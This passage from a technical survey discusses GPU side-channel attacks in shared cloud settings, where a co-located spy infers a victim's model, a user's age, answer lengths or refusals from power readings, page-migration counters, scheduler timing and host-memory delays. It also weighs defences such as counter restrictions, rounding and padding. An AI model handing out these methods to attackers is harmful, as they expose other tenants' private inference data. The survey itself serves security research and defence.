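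The 12 candidates are small models that people would rarely need to offload. RoBERTa-large's weights, for example, take up about 0.7 GB at two bytes each and fit easily into an instance with 10 GB of memory. A victim that keeps such a model on the GPU copies the weights only once, when loading it. The attack is more relevant to models that don't fit into their instance, but Miao and colleagues didn't test any that large.

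### Recognising a model from power and temperature

Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded the power draw and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 seven times a second, for 120 seconds at a time, while a model ran repeatedly. Larger models generally drew more power and heated the GPU faster.

Four of the eight language models are versions of T5, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would name the right family half the time. A second classifier then identified the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that compare tokens) in the T5 models and the number of layers in Meta's two models, and it was right in every test. Each version of T5 has a different number of heads, so finding this number amounts to picking one of four known models. An unfamiliar model with the same number of heads might draw quite different power.

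Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. This avoids the problem in InferNet, where heat from earlier work probably helped the classifier. But every recording then shows the temperature rising from the same cold start, which a spy on a busy cloud GPU wouldn't see. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't need to wait for the GPU to cool, because a victim usually runs one model continuously. In that case, power would still depend on the model, but the temperature would settle at a nearly constant value that also depends on the room and the fans.

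Running other programs on the GPU made little difference to the classifier's accuracy in these tests. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the victim, it still identified the right family 89.25% of the time on average. However, the tests used only a few fixed programs, and tenants who start and stop at irregular times could disturb the readings more.

The paper's threat model puts the spy and the victim in different MIG instances, but its description of the experiments does not specify whether or how the A40 was divided. The accuracy figures therefore show what a shared card's power draw reveals, but they don't establish that a tenant in another instance can read it. Fu and colleagues provided some evidence of such access on an A100, where an ordinary user's process in a container with one small MIG instance could read the power draw of the whole card.

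### Inferring a user's age from power

Fu and colleagues tried to learn something about the user's text instead of identifying the model. They attacked Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts language model that stores part of what it has read in a recurrent state, a set of numbers that it updates with every token. Unlike a KV cache, the recurrent state has a fixed size, but its values depend on the text and influence which experts the model uses for the next tokens.

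The attack measures this influence with a batch of 16 conversations. One belongs to the user, and the other 15 are copies of a conversation the spy knows. All 16 receive the same eight tokens of public text. For each token, the 15 copies use the same six experts in each of 40 layers, so together they produce 8 × 40 × 6 = 1,920 groups of expert calculations on the GPU. The user's conversation adds a group whenever it needs an expert that the copies don't use. In a test with 32 histories, this added between 209 and 465 groups.

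The extra groups take time, so the card's power stays high for longer. The spy records when the power falls and compares that time with the time for a batch containing only copies of the known conversation. Fu and colleagues repeated the work on many copies of the stored state to make the difference large enough to measure. With this repetition, the power fell about 1.1 seconds later on average in the same test. The spy repeats the measurement with four known conversations and estimates the user's age from the four delays.

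In the first experiment, the researchers isolated the recurrent state by using a common public text for everything else the model stores. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years, and the attack reduced this by 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.0 years, across 60 authors). The improvement fell to 1.7 years in the second experiment, where the service stored each conversation as it normally would and the spy sent the public text itself.

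This is good evidence that whole-card power can carry information about private text, but the spy had unusual help. The service let the spy add text to other users' conversations, though not see the answers. In the first experiment, the spy needed 320 seconds for each author, with two 40-second measurements for each of the four known conversations. Fu and colleagues also ran the spy directly on the host computer instead of in a second instance. Their container test shows that a tenant can obtain the power readings, but they didn't run the complete attack from a container.

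### How page migration leaks on the GH200

The GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU on one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's main memory directly. These reads are slower than reads from the GPU's own memory, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. After 256 reads of a region, it notifies the driver, which moves a 64 KB page to GPU memory. *PAGE404* reports that the GPU has 256 counters in eight sets of 32, and that each counter covers a 2 MB region of main memory. All MIG instances share these counters.

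A spy can't read the counters, but it can tell when one of its own pages has moved because reads from that page become faster. The first attack resembles Prime+Probe on a cache. Suppose the spy reads a page 254 times and pauses. If another program then uses 32 other regions from the same set, the hardware reassigns the spy's counter to one of them. When the spy reads its page twice more, the page moves only if the counter kept its value, so a page that stays put shows that another program's memory use displaced the counter.

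To choose regions from one set, the spy needs to know how physical addresses map to the counters. PAGE404 worked out this mapping with a modified driver, which a tenant couldn't install. The attack itself avoids needing the mapping by using 512 MB pages. Each page contains 256 regions of 2 MB, which together use all 256 counters.

The second attack measures how long the driver takes to move a page. On an idle machine, the spy can read the page another 20 to 30 times after reaching the threshold before the driver moves it. The driver handles requests from all the containers, so the spy's page may have to wait while the driver allocates memory or deals with a page fault for another tenant. The length of the wait reveals when a victim starts GPU work, allocates memory or shuts down.

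The shared counters carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors when used as a covert channel between two MIG instances. Using two sets at once raised this to 15,500 bits a second, with about 5% errors. A channel based on the driver's delay is easier to build than the counter channel. It carried 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half of all runs because the sender couldn't control the delay reliably.

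The researchers also used both methods to recognise a victim's program. The table gives the F-measure of the best classifier.

| Victim's program | What the spy measured | Number of programs | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample programs | Delay | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language models | Delay | 20 | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmarks | Delay | 25 | 89.0% |
| Short GPU calculations | Displaced counters | 10 | 94.5% |

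The CPU benchmarks don't use the GPU, so this attack could also affect tenants who run only ordinary CPU software. The paper attributes the leak to a lock on the list of memory areas that a process uses. The driver has to read this list before it moves a page, and it waits if a CPU thread is changing it. But each process has its own list and lock, so this explanation fits delays inside the spy's own process better than delays caused by a victim in another. The cause may instead be competition for CPU time or for some other part of the operating system. The classifier's accuracy still shows that a signal reaches the spy.

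### How close the tests come to normal use

PAGE404 tested whether a classifier trained on recordings from one cloud works on another. The training recordings came from 20 language models running on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research cloud, and the test used a GH200 rented from Lambda, a commercial provider. The two machines had different driver and CUDA versions. The classifier identified the model correctly 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is a stricter test than InferNet's main one, which used a single machine.

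The 72% comes from features of the burst of activity when a program loads its model. A service might load a model once and then answer requests for weeks, so a spy that arrives later would miss the burst. The spy could still see the driver handle other requests, but the test doesn't show how much those requests reveal about the model.

The attack also uses a lot of memory. A page that has moved to the GPU can't be used for another measurement, and the spy leaves a gap after each page so that the driver doesn't move the next one early. Each reading therefore uses 128 KB of address space. A 45-second recording of a CPU benchmark takes about 737,000 readings and roughly 90 GB. Recordings of language models need less, about 15 GB for 120,000 readings, but a spy recording all day would have to keep releasing and reallocating memory.

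How the victim allocates memory also matters. Most GPU programs copy their data to GPU memory first and don't use the migration counters. For the test with ten short calculations, the researchers changed how the victims allocated memory so that the GPU would read main memory directly. The 94.5% in the table therefore applies to programs written this way. The tests based on the driver's delay didn't need this change because they detect how the victim uses the driver.

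In the most detailed attack, the spy estimated how many tokens a language model had processed in the prompt and answer combined. The victim ran Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on one prompt at a time. The spy detected when the victim's program began to shut down and used a linear formula to convert the running time into a token count. The average error was 4.6 tokens.

That error is small compared with the differences between the conversations. The experiment used 20 prompts, and the conversations ranged from 23 to 146 tokens in total. Guessing the median, 52, every time would have been off by 42 tokens on average. But the prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens, so nearly all the variation came from the answers. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a spy could measure the length of a long prompt, which the model processes all at once and much faster per token than an answer.

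The victim was also very slow, taking 39.4 seconds to write 128 tokens, or about 0.3 seconds per token. An error of 4.6 tokens therefore corresponds to about 1.5 seconds, in which a service that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 75. The spy takes thousands of readings a second and might time a faster model more exactly, but the published error can't be assumed to apply to faster models.

A larger difficulty is that the shutdown signal appears because the victim starts a program for one prompt and closes it afterwards. A normal service keeps the program running and often processes several conversations together, so a spy would have to find the end of each answer without that signal and separate one user's answer from the others.

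### The case for taking PAGE404 seriously

PAGE404 gives several reasons to think tenants could face this attack. The spy needs only an ordinary user's permissions inside its own instance, and earlier research describes how attackers can get onto the same cloud machine as a chosen victim. On the GH200, containers are currently the only way to give MIG instances to different tenants, because NVIDIA's virtual GPU software doesn't support Arm processors. All the tenants therefore depend on one driver.

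The researchers also expect more programs to use main memory directly. A KV cache can outgrow the GPU's memory when conversations are long or numerous, and the GH200 is designed to let such data overflow into main memory. A language model whose cache overflows this way would trigger the migration counters without any change to its code. The researchers didn't test one in the counter attack, so it is unknown how much those counts would reveal about a conversation.

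NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse-grained and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers answer that their attacks don't need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse-grained, since the attacks recover a program's identity or a rough length but no text. Whether that is harmless depends on the tenant. A company might not mind a neighbour knowing that it runs Llama, but might object to the neighbour seeing how busy its service is.

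A more precise version may be possible because two tenants' pages can lie in the same 2 MB region and therefore share a counter. A spy could bring the counter close to the threshold, let the victim run, and then count how many more times it must read its own page before the page moves. The paper estimates that this would reveal the victim's number of accesses to within 5%, but lists it as future work and reports no attack on a real program.

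The conference's reviewers valued the hardware analysis but raised similar concerns about the attacks. They wanted stronger examples, such as recovering a language model's input or output, and noted that the results might not apply to other system architectures.

### Leaks through divided caches and between GPUs

Even hardware that MIG does divide may leak. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) used memory barriers (instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect) to attack MIG's division of the L2 cache. According to Fu and colleagues, the attack identifies models, infers sequence lengths, and can distinguish prompts of equal length in a mixture-of-experts model. This challenges MIG more seriously than a leak through a shared bus does, because NVIDIA presents the separate cache banks as part of the protection.

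Fu and colleagues also describe GhostAccess, an attack on unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses. The GPU's writes to this memory reach the CPU's last-level cache, and GhostAccess uses them to identify another tenant's machine-learning programs, including language models, with more than 99% accuracy. That figure is hard to compare with the others without knowing the number of candidate programs and how the tenants shared the machine.

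Virtual machines don't necessarily solve the problem either. *PAGE404* cites MIGraine, an attack that uses delays in handling page faults and works across MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU. Virtual machines have their own drivers, but a manager on the host still coordinates them, and *PAGE404* suggests that its own delay signal could reappear there.

A provider could also give each tenant a whole GPU, but the tenants may then share the links between GPUs. *NVBleed* demonstrates leaks through NVLink from delays and from readable traffic counters, and includes a side-channel attack between virtual machines. *PAGE404* points out that attacks based on delays must fill the link with traffic. This is difficult on the GH200, where the link between the CPU and GPU carries up to 900 GB a second.

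### Which attacks need a reading that an administrator can switch off

The attacks by Chaudhuri and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues on a shared GPU both need NVML's power readings, so an administrator who blocks these readings stops both attacks as the researchers carried them out. NVIDIA advised Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable telemetry under MIG. Blocking access to traffic counters likewise stops the attacks in *NVBleed* that use them, but not its timing attacks.

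Blocking access to a measurement may not remove the leak behind it. Miao and colleagues used NVML's bus throughput reading to recognise the 12 language models, so their published attack would fail without it. But they also built a covert channel between MIG instances in which the receiver never reads NVML. The receiver repeatedly copies a small block of data from main memory and times each copy, which takes longer when the sender uses the bus. The channel carried 6,800 bits a second with an error rate of 3.3%.

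To receive 6,800 bits a second, the program must take a reading at least every 0.15 milliseconds, more than 100 times as often as NVML provides one. A spy could time its copies in the same way to watch a victim load weights. These readings would be noisier than NVML's byte counts, and Miao and colleagues didn't try to recognise models with them, so we don't know how accurate that would be. The experiment shows that bus traffic can still be detected after an administrator blocks NVML's figure.

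The spy in *PAGE404* measures only the speed of its own memory reads. It needs no telemetry and never reads the migration counters, so blocking performance counters wouldn't stop the attack. The researchers instead propose that NVIDIA divide the migration counters among the MIG instances and keep one tenant's requests to the driver from delaying another's. Gu and colleagues' attack with memory barriers also works through the memory system, so switching off NVML's power and traffic figures wouldn't remove its cause.

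## Does restricting access to counters and memory figures stop the leak?

After the 2018 disclosure, NVIDIA changed its drivers so that only administrators can read performance counters by default. This stops attacks that depend on the counters, but ordinary programs can still see how much memory is free, and some newer attacks need only a clock. Song, Cao and colleagues inferred the length of a language model's answers from a different GPU in the same machine, even with the counters restricted (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, 2026).

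### How NVIDIA closed the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and sent a draft of their paper to AMD and Intel. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) rates the issue's severity as 2.2 out of 10, which counts as low. Foss's *Security Bulletin*, a notice for IBM's customers, describes it as a flaw in the counters that could let a local user obtain sensitive information.

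NVIDIA fixed the problem on Linux in stages. Its *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93* introduced a setting that let administrators block other users' access to the counters. NVIDIA announced updated drivers on 22 February 2019, which its *Linux x64 (AMD64/EM64T) Display Driver 418.43* (2019) lists as that version's release date. But the restriction became the default only in the next version, according to NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56*, so someone who installed 418.43 and didn't change the settings would still have had open counters.

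On Windows, NVIDIA added a control panel page where an administrator could choose who may read the counters, then changed the default in the following release. In its *Security Bulletin* (2019), NVIDIA told users to install the new drivers, but the release notes for the first of these Windows drivers also referred users to further steps they had to take themselves.

By default on Linux, only root and users with a broad administrative permission can read the counters. NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues* gives security as the reason and says an administrator can "accept the security risk" and open the counters to developers.

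### Where the restriction doesn't reach

The setting protects a machine only if nobody has changed it. Crusoe's *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a cloud provider's support page, explains how a customer with administrator rights can open the counters to non-admin users on a machine with an H100. This does little harm if the customer has the whole GPU, but on a shared machine, using the older setting to open the counters for one developer opens them for every user.

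According to NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, administrators can grant three separate permissions from driver series R610 onwards, each to a single user or group. One lets a user profile within a program's own context, another adds readings for the whole device, and the third allows hardware tracing. If the older setting leaves the counters open, however, every user has full access regardless of the new permissions.

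Even the narrowest permission may be enough to repeat the 2018 counter attacks, because the spy in those attacks read only its own counts. Withholding device-wide readings would stop an attack like the one on Android phones, but not necessarily attacks based on contention.

In their paper on InferNet, Anwar and colleagues object that some cloud platforms still offer old versions of CUDA and that users may be able to run old profilers in containers. The driver's age probably matters more than the profiler's, because the driver checks the permission. NVIDIA says that profiling from inside a container requires access on the host or a container that an administrator has started with extra rights. An old profiler that needs the counters should therefore fail on a machine with a current driver and the default setting. The objection is strongest for machines that still run an old driver, or where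 somebody has opened the counters to make old software work.

The restriction also doesn't apply to the call that returns free memory, or to NVML's power and temperature readings. Operators therefore need a separate step to follow NVIDIA's advice to Chaudhuri and colleagues, which was to disable telemetry under MIG.

Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant's data even from whoever operates the machine. On the H100, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode encrypts data passing between the CPU and the GPU and disables the performance counters. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size or duration, so a spy that can measure the resulting delays without the counters may still learn something about the victim's work.

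### Limiting the free-memory reading

Removing the free-memory call would stop the attacks that use it, but many ordinary programs need to know how much memory they can allocate. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore tested two ways of making the call less useful to a spy. Rate limiting restricts how often a program can make the call. Rounding reports memory use in coarse steps, so small allocations often leave the figure unchanged.

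Researchers recorded 50 popular websites and retrained the classifier with each defence in place. The retraining matters because a spy who knew about the defence could do the same.

| Defence | Precision of the website attack |
|---|---|
| Strict rate limit | About 40% |
| Rounding to 8 MB | About 7% |
| Rounding to 4 MB and a rate limit | About 4% |
| Random guessing among 50 sites | 2% |

Rate limiting had a much larger effect on the covert channel that uses memory allocation. The last column of the table below shows the channel's speed divided by the number of queries.

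| Queries allowed per second | Bits received per second | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (about 16,000) | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Limiting how often a program can make queries slows a covert channel proportionally, because the channel carries about one bit per query. An attack that identifies websites needs far fewer bits. Picking out one of 50 equally likely sites takes 5.6 bits, and a single reading of free memory can supply several of them because pages use different amounts of memory.

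A spy program can learn a page's total memory use even from infrequent readings, which helps explain why rounding did more than rate limiting. Most of the allocations for a full-screen page were 128 KB. Suppose one page causes 50 of these allocations and another 120, roughly the numbers for Google and Amazon, and the browser keeps the memory while the page is open. The pages then use 6.25 MB and 15 MB. A program that reads memory use twice a second misses the order and timing of the allocations, but it still gets both totals to the nearest 128 KB. If all pages use between 0 and 16 MB, it can distinguish about 128 amounts, or 7 bits. Rounding to 8 MB leaves only two or three amounts, or at most 1.6 bits.

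A spy could get around the rounding by allocating memory itself. If it adds 128 KB at a time until the reported figure jumps, the number of steps shows how close the total was to the next boundary. With 4 MB rounding this takes at most 32 steps, and a search that halves the range each time needs only five. The victim's memory use has to stay the same throughout, so a rate limit makes the method much harder to use on a page that is still loading, but would hardly protect a program whose memory use stays constant for minutes. The 2018 study didn't test this attack.

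The best defence also depends on the secret. The keystroke attack needs times accurate to a few milliseconds, so limiting the spy to two queries a second would stop it. Rounding memory figures to 512 KB wouldn't, because each redraw of the password box used 1,024 KB. For a growing KV cache, rounding helps more than limiting queries. If a model stores 128 KiB per token, rounding to 8 MiB limits the spy to steps of 64 tokens. That would hide the difference between 200 and 250 tokens but not between 200 and 2,000. Limiting the spy to one query a second wouldn't hide the larger difference either.

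Rounding memory figures to multiples of 8 MB has little effect on ordinary programs, because 8 MB is 0.01% of the memory on an 80 GB GPU. A strict rate limit on memory queries causes more trouble for a program that checks free memory before each allocation.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected similar limits to work for performance counters but didn't test them. Rounding may be less effective for counters because, unlike the free memory figure, they keep rising as long as contention continues. If the driver rounds cache misses to the nearest 1,000, a spy can let each kernel run until it has caused 100,000 misses, which keeps the rounding error to at most 0.5%. The spy loses detail about when the victim was active but still gets an accurate total.

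### Adding noise, changing the order and padding

An operator can also try to change the victim's activity instead of the readings, for example by adding dummy kernels or memory transfers to hide the real ones. The dummy work uses GPU time and power, and random variation becomes less effective when the victim repeats the same computation.

The spy can then average out the noise over many measurements, which is possible when a network answers the same kind of request all day but not when someone types a password only once.

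The evidence on noise comes mostly from tests of attacks rather than defences. Kim and colleagues tested their attack while other programs were running, and their results suggest that irregular noise helps a defender more than steady noise. The attack's F-measure for identifying one of 20 neural networks averaged 73.74% across these tests, and the lowest was about 50%, far above the 5% expected from guessing. The extra programs also took GPU time from the victim.

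Dummy work can even help the attacker. Song and colleagues found that their attack on a language model worked only when other traffic kept the computer's main memory busy. On an otherwise idle machine, the attacker detected none of 30 periods of activity. When the attacker generated extra traffic, it detected all 30. An operator who added dummy memory transfers to hide a victim's activity might therefore make this attack possible.

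Random scheduling changes the timing or order of operations. This may make it harder for a spy to follow a network layer by layer, but it leaves the totals unchanged. If a scheduler divides 100 milliseconds of the victim's work into turns of random length, a spy that can measure the turns can still add them up to get 100 milliseconds. Switching between programs more often would also slow the work down. None of the main attack studies measured random scheduling as a defence on a real GPU.

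Padding is more reliable because it makes different secrets produce the same reading. A program can allocate memory in large fixed blocks instead of reserving it all at the start. If the example model uses blocks of 1,024 tokens, every prompt up to that length takes 128 MiB. A 200-token prompt needs only 25 MiB, so padding wastes the other 103 MiB.

Padding also has to cover every quantity the spy can measure. Fixed memory blocks don't change how many operations the GPU performs, and equal loads for all experts don't hide which parts of memory the experts read. CipherGenome's overheads are among the few that have been measured, but they apply to expert loads in a different setting, so an operator can't add them to the overhead of padded memory to estimate the total for complete protection.

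### Why operators keep the counters

Without the counters, a developer can't tell from running time alone whether a slow kernel is waiting for memory or for arithmetic units, and the two problems need different solutions. NVIDIA calls the counters integral to its developer tools.

These measurements can also help detect attacks. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes using side-channel signals to detect tampered GPU code. A monitoring program can record how a trusted kernel behaves and raise an alarm when a later run departs from that record. Both this method and the attacks work because the same code leaves nearly the same trace when run on the same kind of input. If an intruder makes the code read additional memory, the counts should change.

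Operators can still do this under NVIDIA's default, because the monitoring program can run with administrator rights. The conflict arises when tenants want to profile or check their own programs on a shared GPU. An operator can avoid it by giving them a separate GPU for this work. The new permissions apply to the whole machine rather than individual GPUs, but NVIDIA notes that users can profile only GPUs they can already access. A user who can access only an unshared GPU can therefore use the counters without observing anyone else.

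### Measuring the victim's turn

A clock is much harder to withhold than a counter. In TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack by Kim and colleagues, the attacker times an empty loop to infer how long the victim's turns last. The loop runs in a single thread and uses hardly any shared hardware, so dividing the caches more strictly wouldn't stop the attack.

The researchers needed a clock that keeps running during the victim's turn. On Ada Lovelace GPUs, the GPU's own clock and counters built from running threads stop while another program is using the GPU, but CUDA's event functions include this time. A program places one event before the kernel and one after it, and CUDA returns the time between them in steps of 0.5 microseconds. These functions need no special permission, and programmers normally use them to time their own code.

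The loop must be longer than one maximum turn (about 2.1 milliseconds) but shorter than two. A shorter loop can finish without interruption, and a longer one returns only the sum of several of the victim's turns. To find the maximum, the researchers ran loops from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds, first alone and then beside another program, and looked for the lengths at which the difference between the two runs jumped.

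A less precise clock would make each measurement less informative. A 2.1-millisecond turn can have about 4,200 different lengths (12 bits) if the clock counts in steps of 0.5 microseconds, but only 21 (4.4 bits) if the steps are 0.1 milliseconds. However, the spy can take around 300 measurements a second, and a pattern can show even if each one is coarse. The spy could also time its kernels from the CPU, where many ordinary programs need an accurate clock.

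The scheduler could instead give every program a turn of fixed length, even if the program finishes early. All the victim's turns would then look the same, but this would waste GPU time. If a victim needs only 0.5 milliseconds of a 2.1-millisecond turn, the GPU is idle for 76% of it. The spy could still see when the victim had no work at all, unless the scheduler also reserved turns for inactive programs.

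MPS removes this signal between two CUDA programs, but it exposes them to direct contention and didn't protect against the website attack. Separate MIG instances should prevent the attack because their programs run on different multiprocessors and don't have to wait for each other.

Kim and colleagues found that browser restrictions make the attack impractical from JavaScript on a web page, so the attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine.

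### Timing reads through the host's memory

Putting each tenant on a different GPU would stop TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, but the GPUs in a server still share main memory. Song and colleagues exploit this with a spy that reserves some main memory and reads it repeatedly from its own GPU. Like the spy in PAGE404, it times its reads, which take longer when the victim's GPU writes to main memory.

The delay can come from the victim's data traffic or from traffic by the input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device uses and keeps the device from accessing memory it has no right to. The IOMMU stores recent translations in a small cache. When a translation is missing from the cache, the IOMMU looks it up in tables in main memory, which takes several extra reads.

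The delay therefore depends on how many different pages of memory the victim touches. A GPU writing 4 GB a second can overwrite a 4 MiB region about 950 times a second or a 256 MiB region about 15 times. The small region needs only a few translations, which stay in the cache, while the large one makes the IOMMU read its tables repeatedly. In the researchers' tests at this speed, writing to the 256 MiB region delayed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with region size up to about 24 MiB and then levelled off.

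The spy gets only a rough idea of the size. A classifier choosing among five possible sizes was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One reading carried 0.86 bits of the 2.32 needed to identify the size, because the three largest sizes looked alike.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off, the delay fell from at least 70 nanoseconds to about zero, and it returned when they turned it back on. They also used a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller (the circuit that handles access to main memory). The victim slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. The researchers didn't observe the table lookups directly, and they could turn off the IOMMU on only one of their three machines. The evidence for a shared memory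 controller is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact cause of the delay.

The spy ran without administrator rights and with NVIDIA's counter restriction in place. It detected the victim from a separate process, a separate container and a different user account, but the tests didn't include separate virtual machines. Used as a covert channel, the delay carried 20 bits a second with at most 2% errors, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds.

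### From a delay to the length of an answer

To attack a language model, the spy measures how long the delay lasts. The victim has too little GPU memory for its model, so it keeps some of the weights in main memory. While generating an answer, the GPU fetches these weights and sends intermediate results, keys and values back to main memory. Only the data it sends back produces a clear signal. The delay lasts until the answer ends, so a longer answer causes a longer delay. After practising on a victim with known answers, the spy can estimate an answer's length from the delay.

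The estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means that both rank the answers in the same order. The spy could therefore tell almost perfectly which answers were longer. The correlation compares only order, so it doesn't measure how many tokens the estimates were off by.

The 0.99 correlation also depends on favourable conditions. The researchers set the length of each answer in advance. When the model decided for itself when to stop, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The spy must also find where each answer begins and ends. In tests with three larger models, it did this in six of nine new runs of the victim's program. It failed when requests were a second or less apart, and it couldn't separate two answers that the model was writing at the same time.

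Models often refuse forbidden requests in one or two sentences, so a short answer may be a refusal. Song and colleagues report the spy's balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. It is the average of two shares: the share of refusals the spy classifies correctly and the share of normal answers it classifies correctly.

| Victim's model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.955 in one run with 44 prompts |
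| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | No better than guessing in one run; two runs failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | No signal, because the model refused only 2 of 22 forbidden requests |

The headline figure of 0.955 thus comes from a single run on the smallest model. Half of the prompts in that test led to refusals, which would be unusual in practice. Suppose a model refuses 1% of 10,000 requests, and the spy classifies both refusals and other answers correctly 95.5% of the time. The spy then finds about 96 refusals and raises about 446 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms are correct. The spy relies only on response time, so it also cannot tell a refusal from a brief answer to a harmless question.

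### Which services leak through host memory

The attack needs a victim that sends data to main memory steadily. In artificial tests, the researchers found no leak when traffic averaged less than about 2 GB a second. They also attacked vLLM while it moved parts of its KV cache to main memory. The spy did no better than guessing in any of four set-ups, even when traffic briefly reached 8.47 GB a second, probably because vLLM sends the data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long pauses between them.

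SGLang, another program for serving models, did leak when it kept weights in main memory. It sent about 6 GB a second back from the GPU almost without interruption, and the spy's estimates of answer length reached a correlation of 0.996 with the true lengths. Running a model this way is slow. SGLang produced about three tokens a second in one test, so a 256-token answer would take almost a minute and a half. A service with many paying users would probably avoid it, but someone running a large model on a cheap GPU might not. The vLLM and SGLang tests also used different machines, so the steadiness of the traffic may not fully explain the different results.

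The most effective defence is to put tenants who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers, which reduced the delay almost to zero. This needs no change to the tenants' programs, but it limits how many tenants can use one server. If six tenants rent one GPU each in a machine with two controllers, at least three have to share a controller. Turning off the IOMMU would also remove the signal, but it would remove the protection against devices that access other tenants' memory.

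Song and colleagues also tested padding, in which a victim that uses a small region of memory writes to extra pages to imitate one that uses a large region. They let the spy retrain with the defence in place. Its balanced accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 0.96 to 0.70 with 64 MiB of padding and to 0.47 with 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing. The victim has to keep writing to all 256 MiB, and the researchers didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

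The padding test concerned the size of the region, whereas the attacks on language models use the duration of the activity. To hide an answer's length, the victim would have to continue the extra writes after the answer ends, either until a fixed time has passed or indefinitely. A service could instead round the duration up. If it continues the writes to the next multiple of 30 seconds, answers that take 31 and 59 seconds look the same, but the spy can still distinguish both from one that takes 20 seconds.
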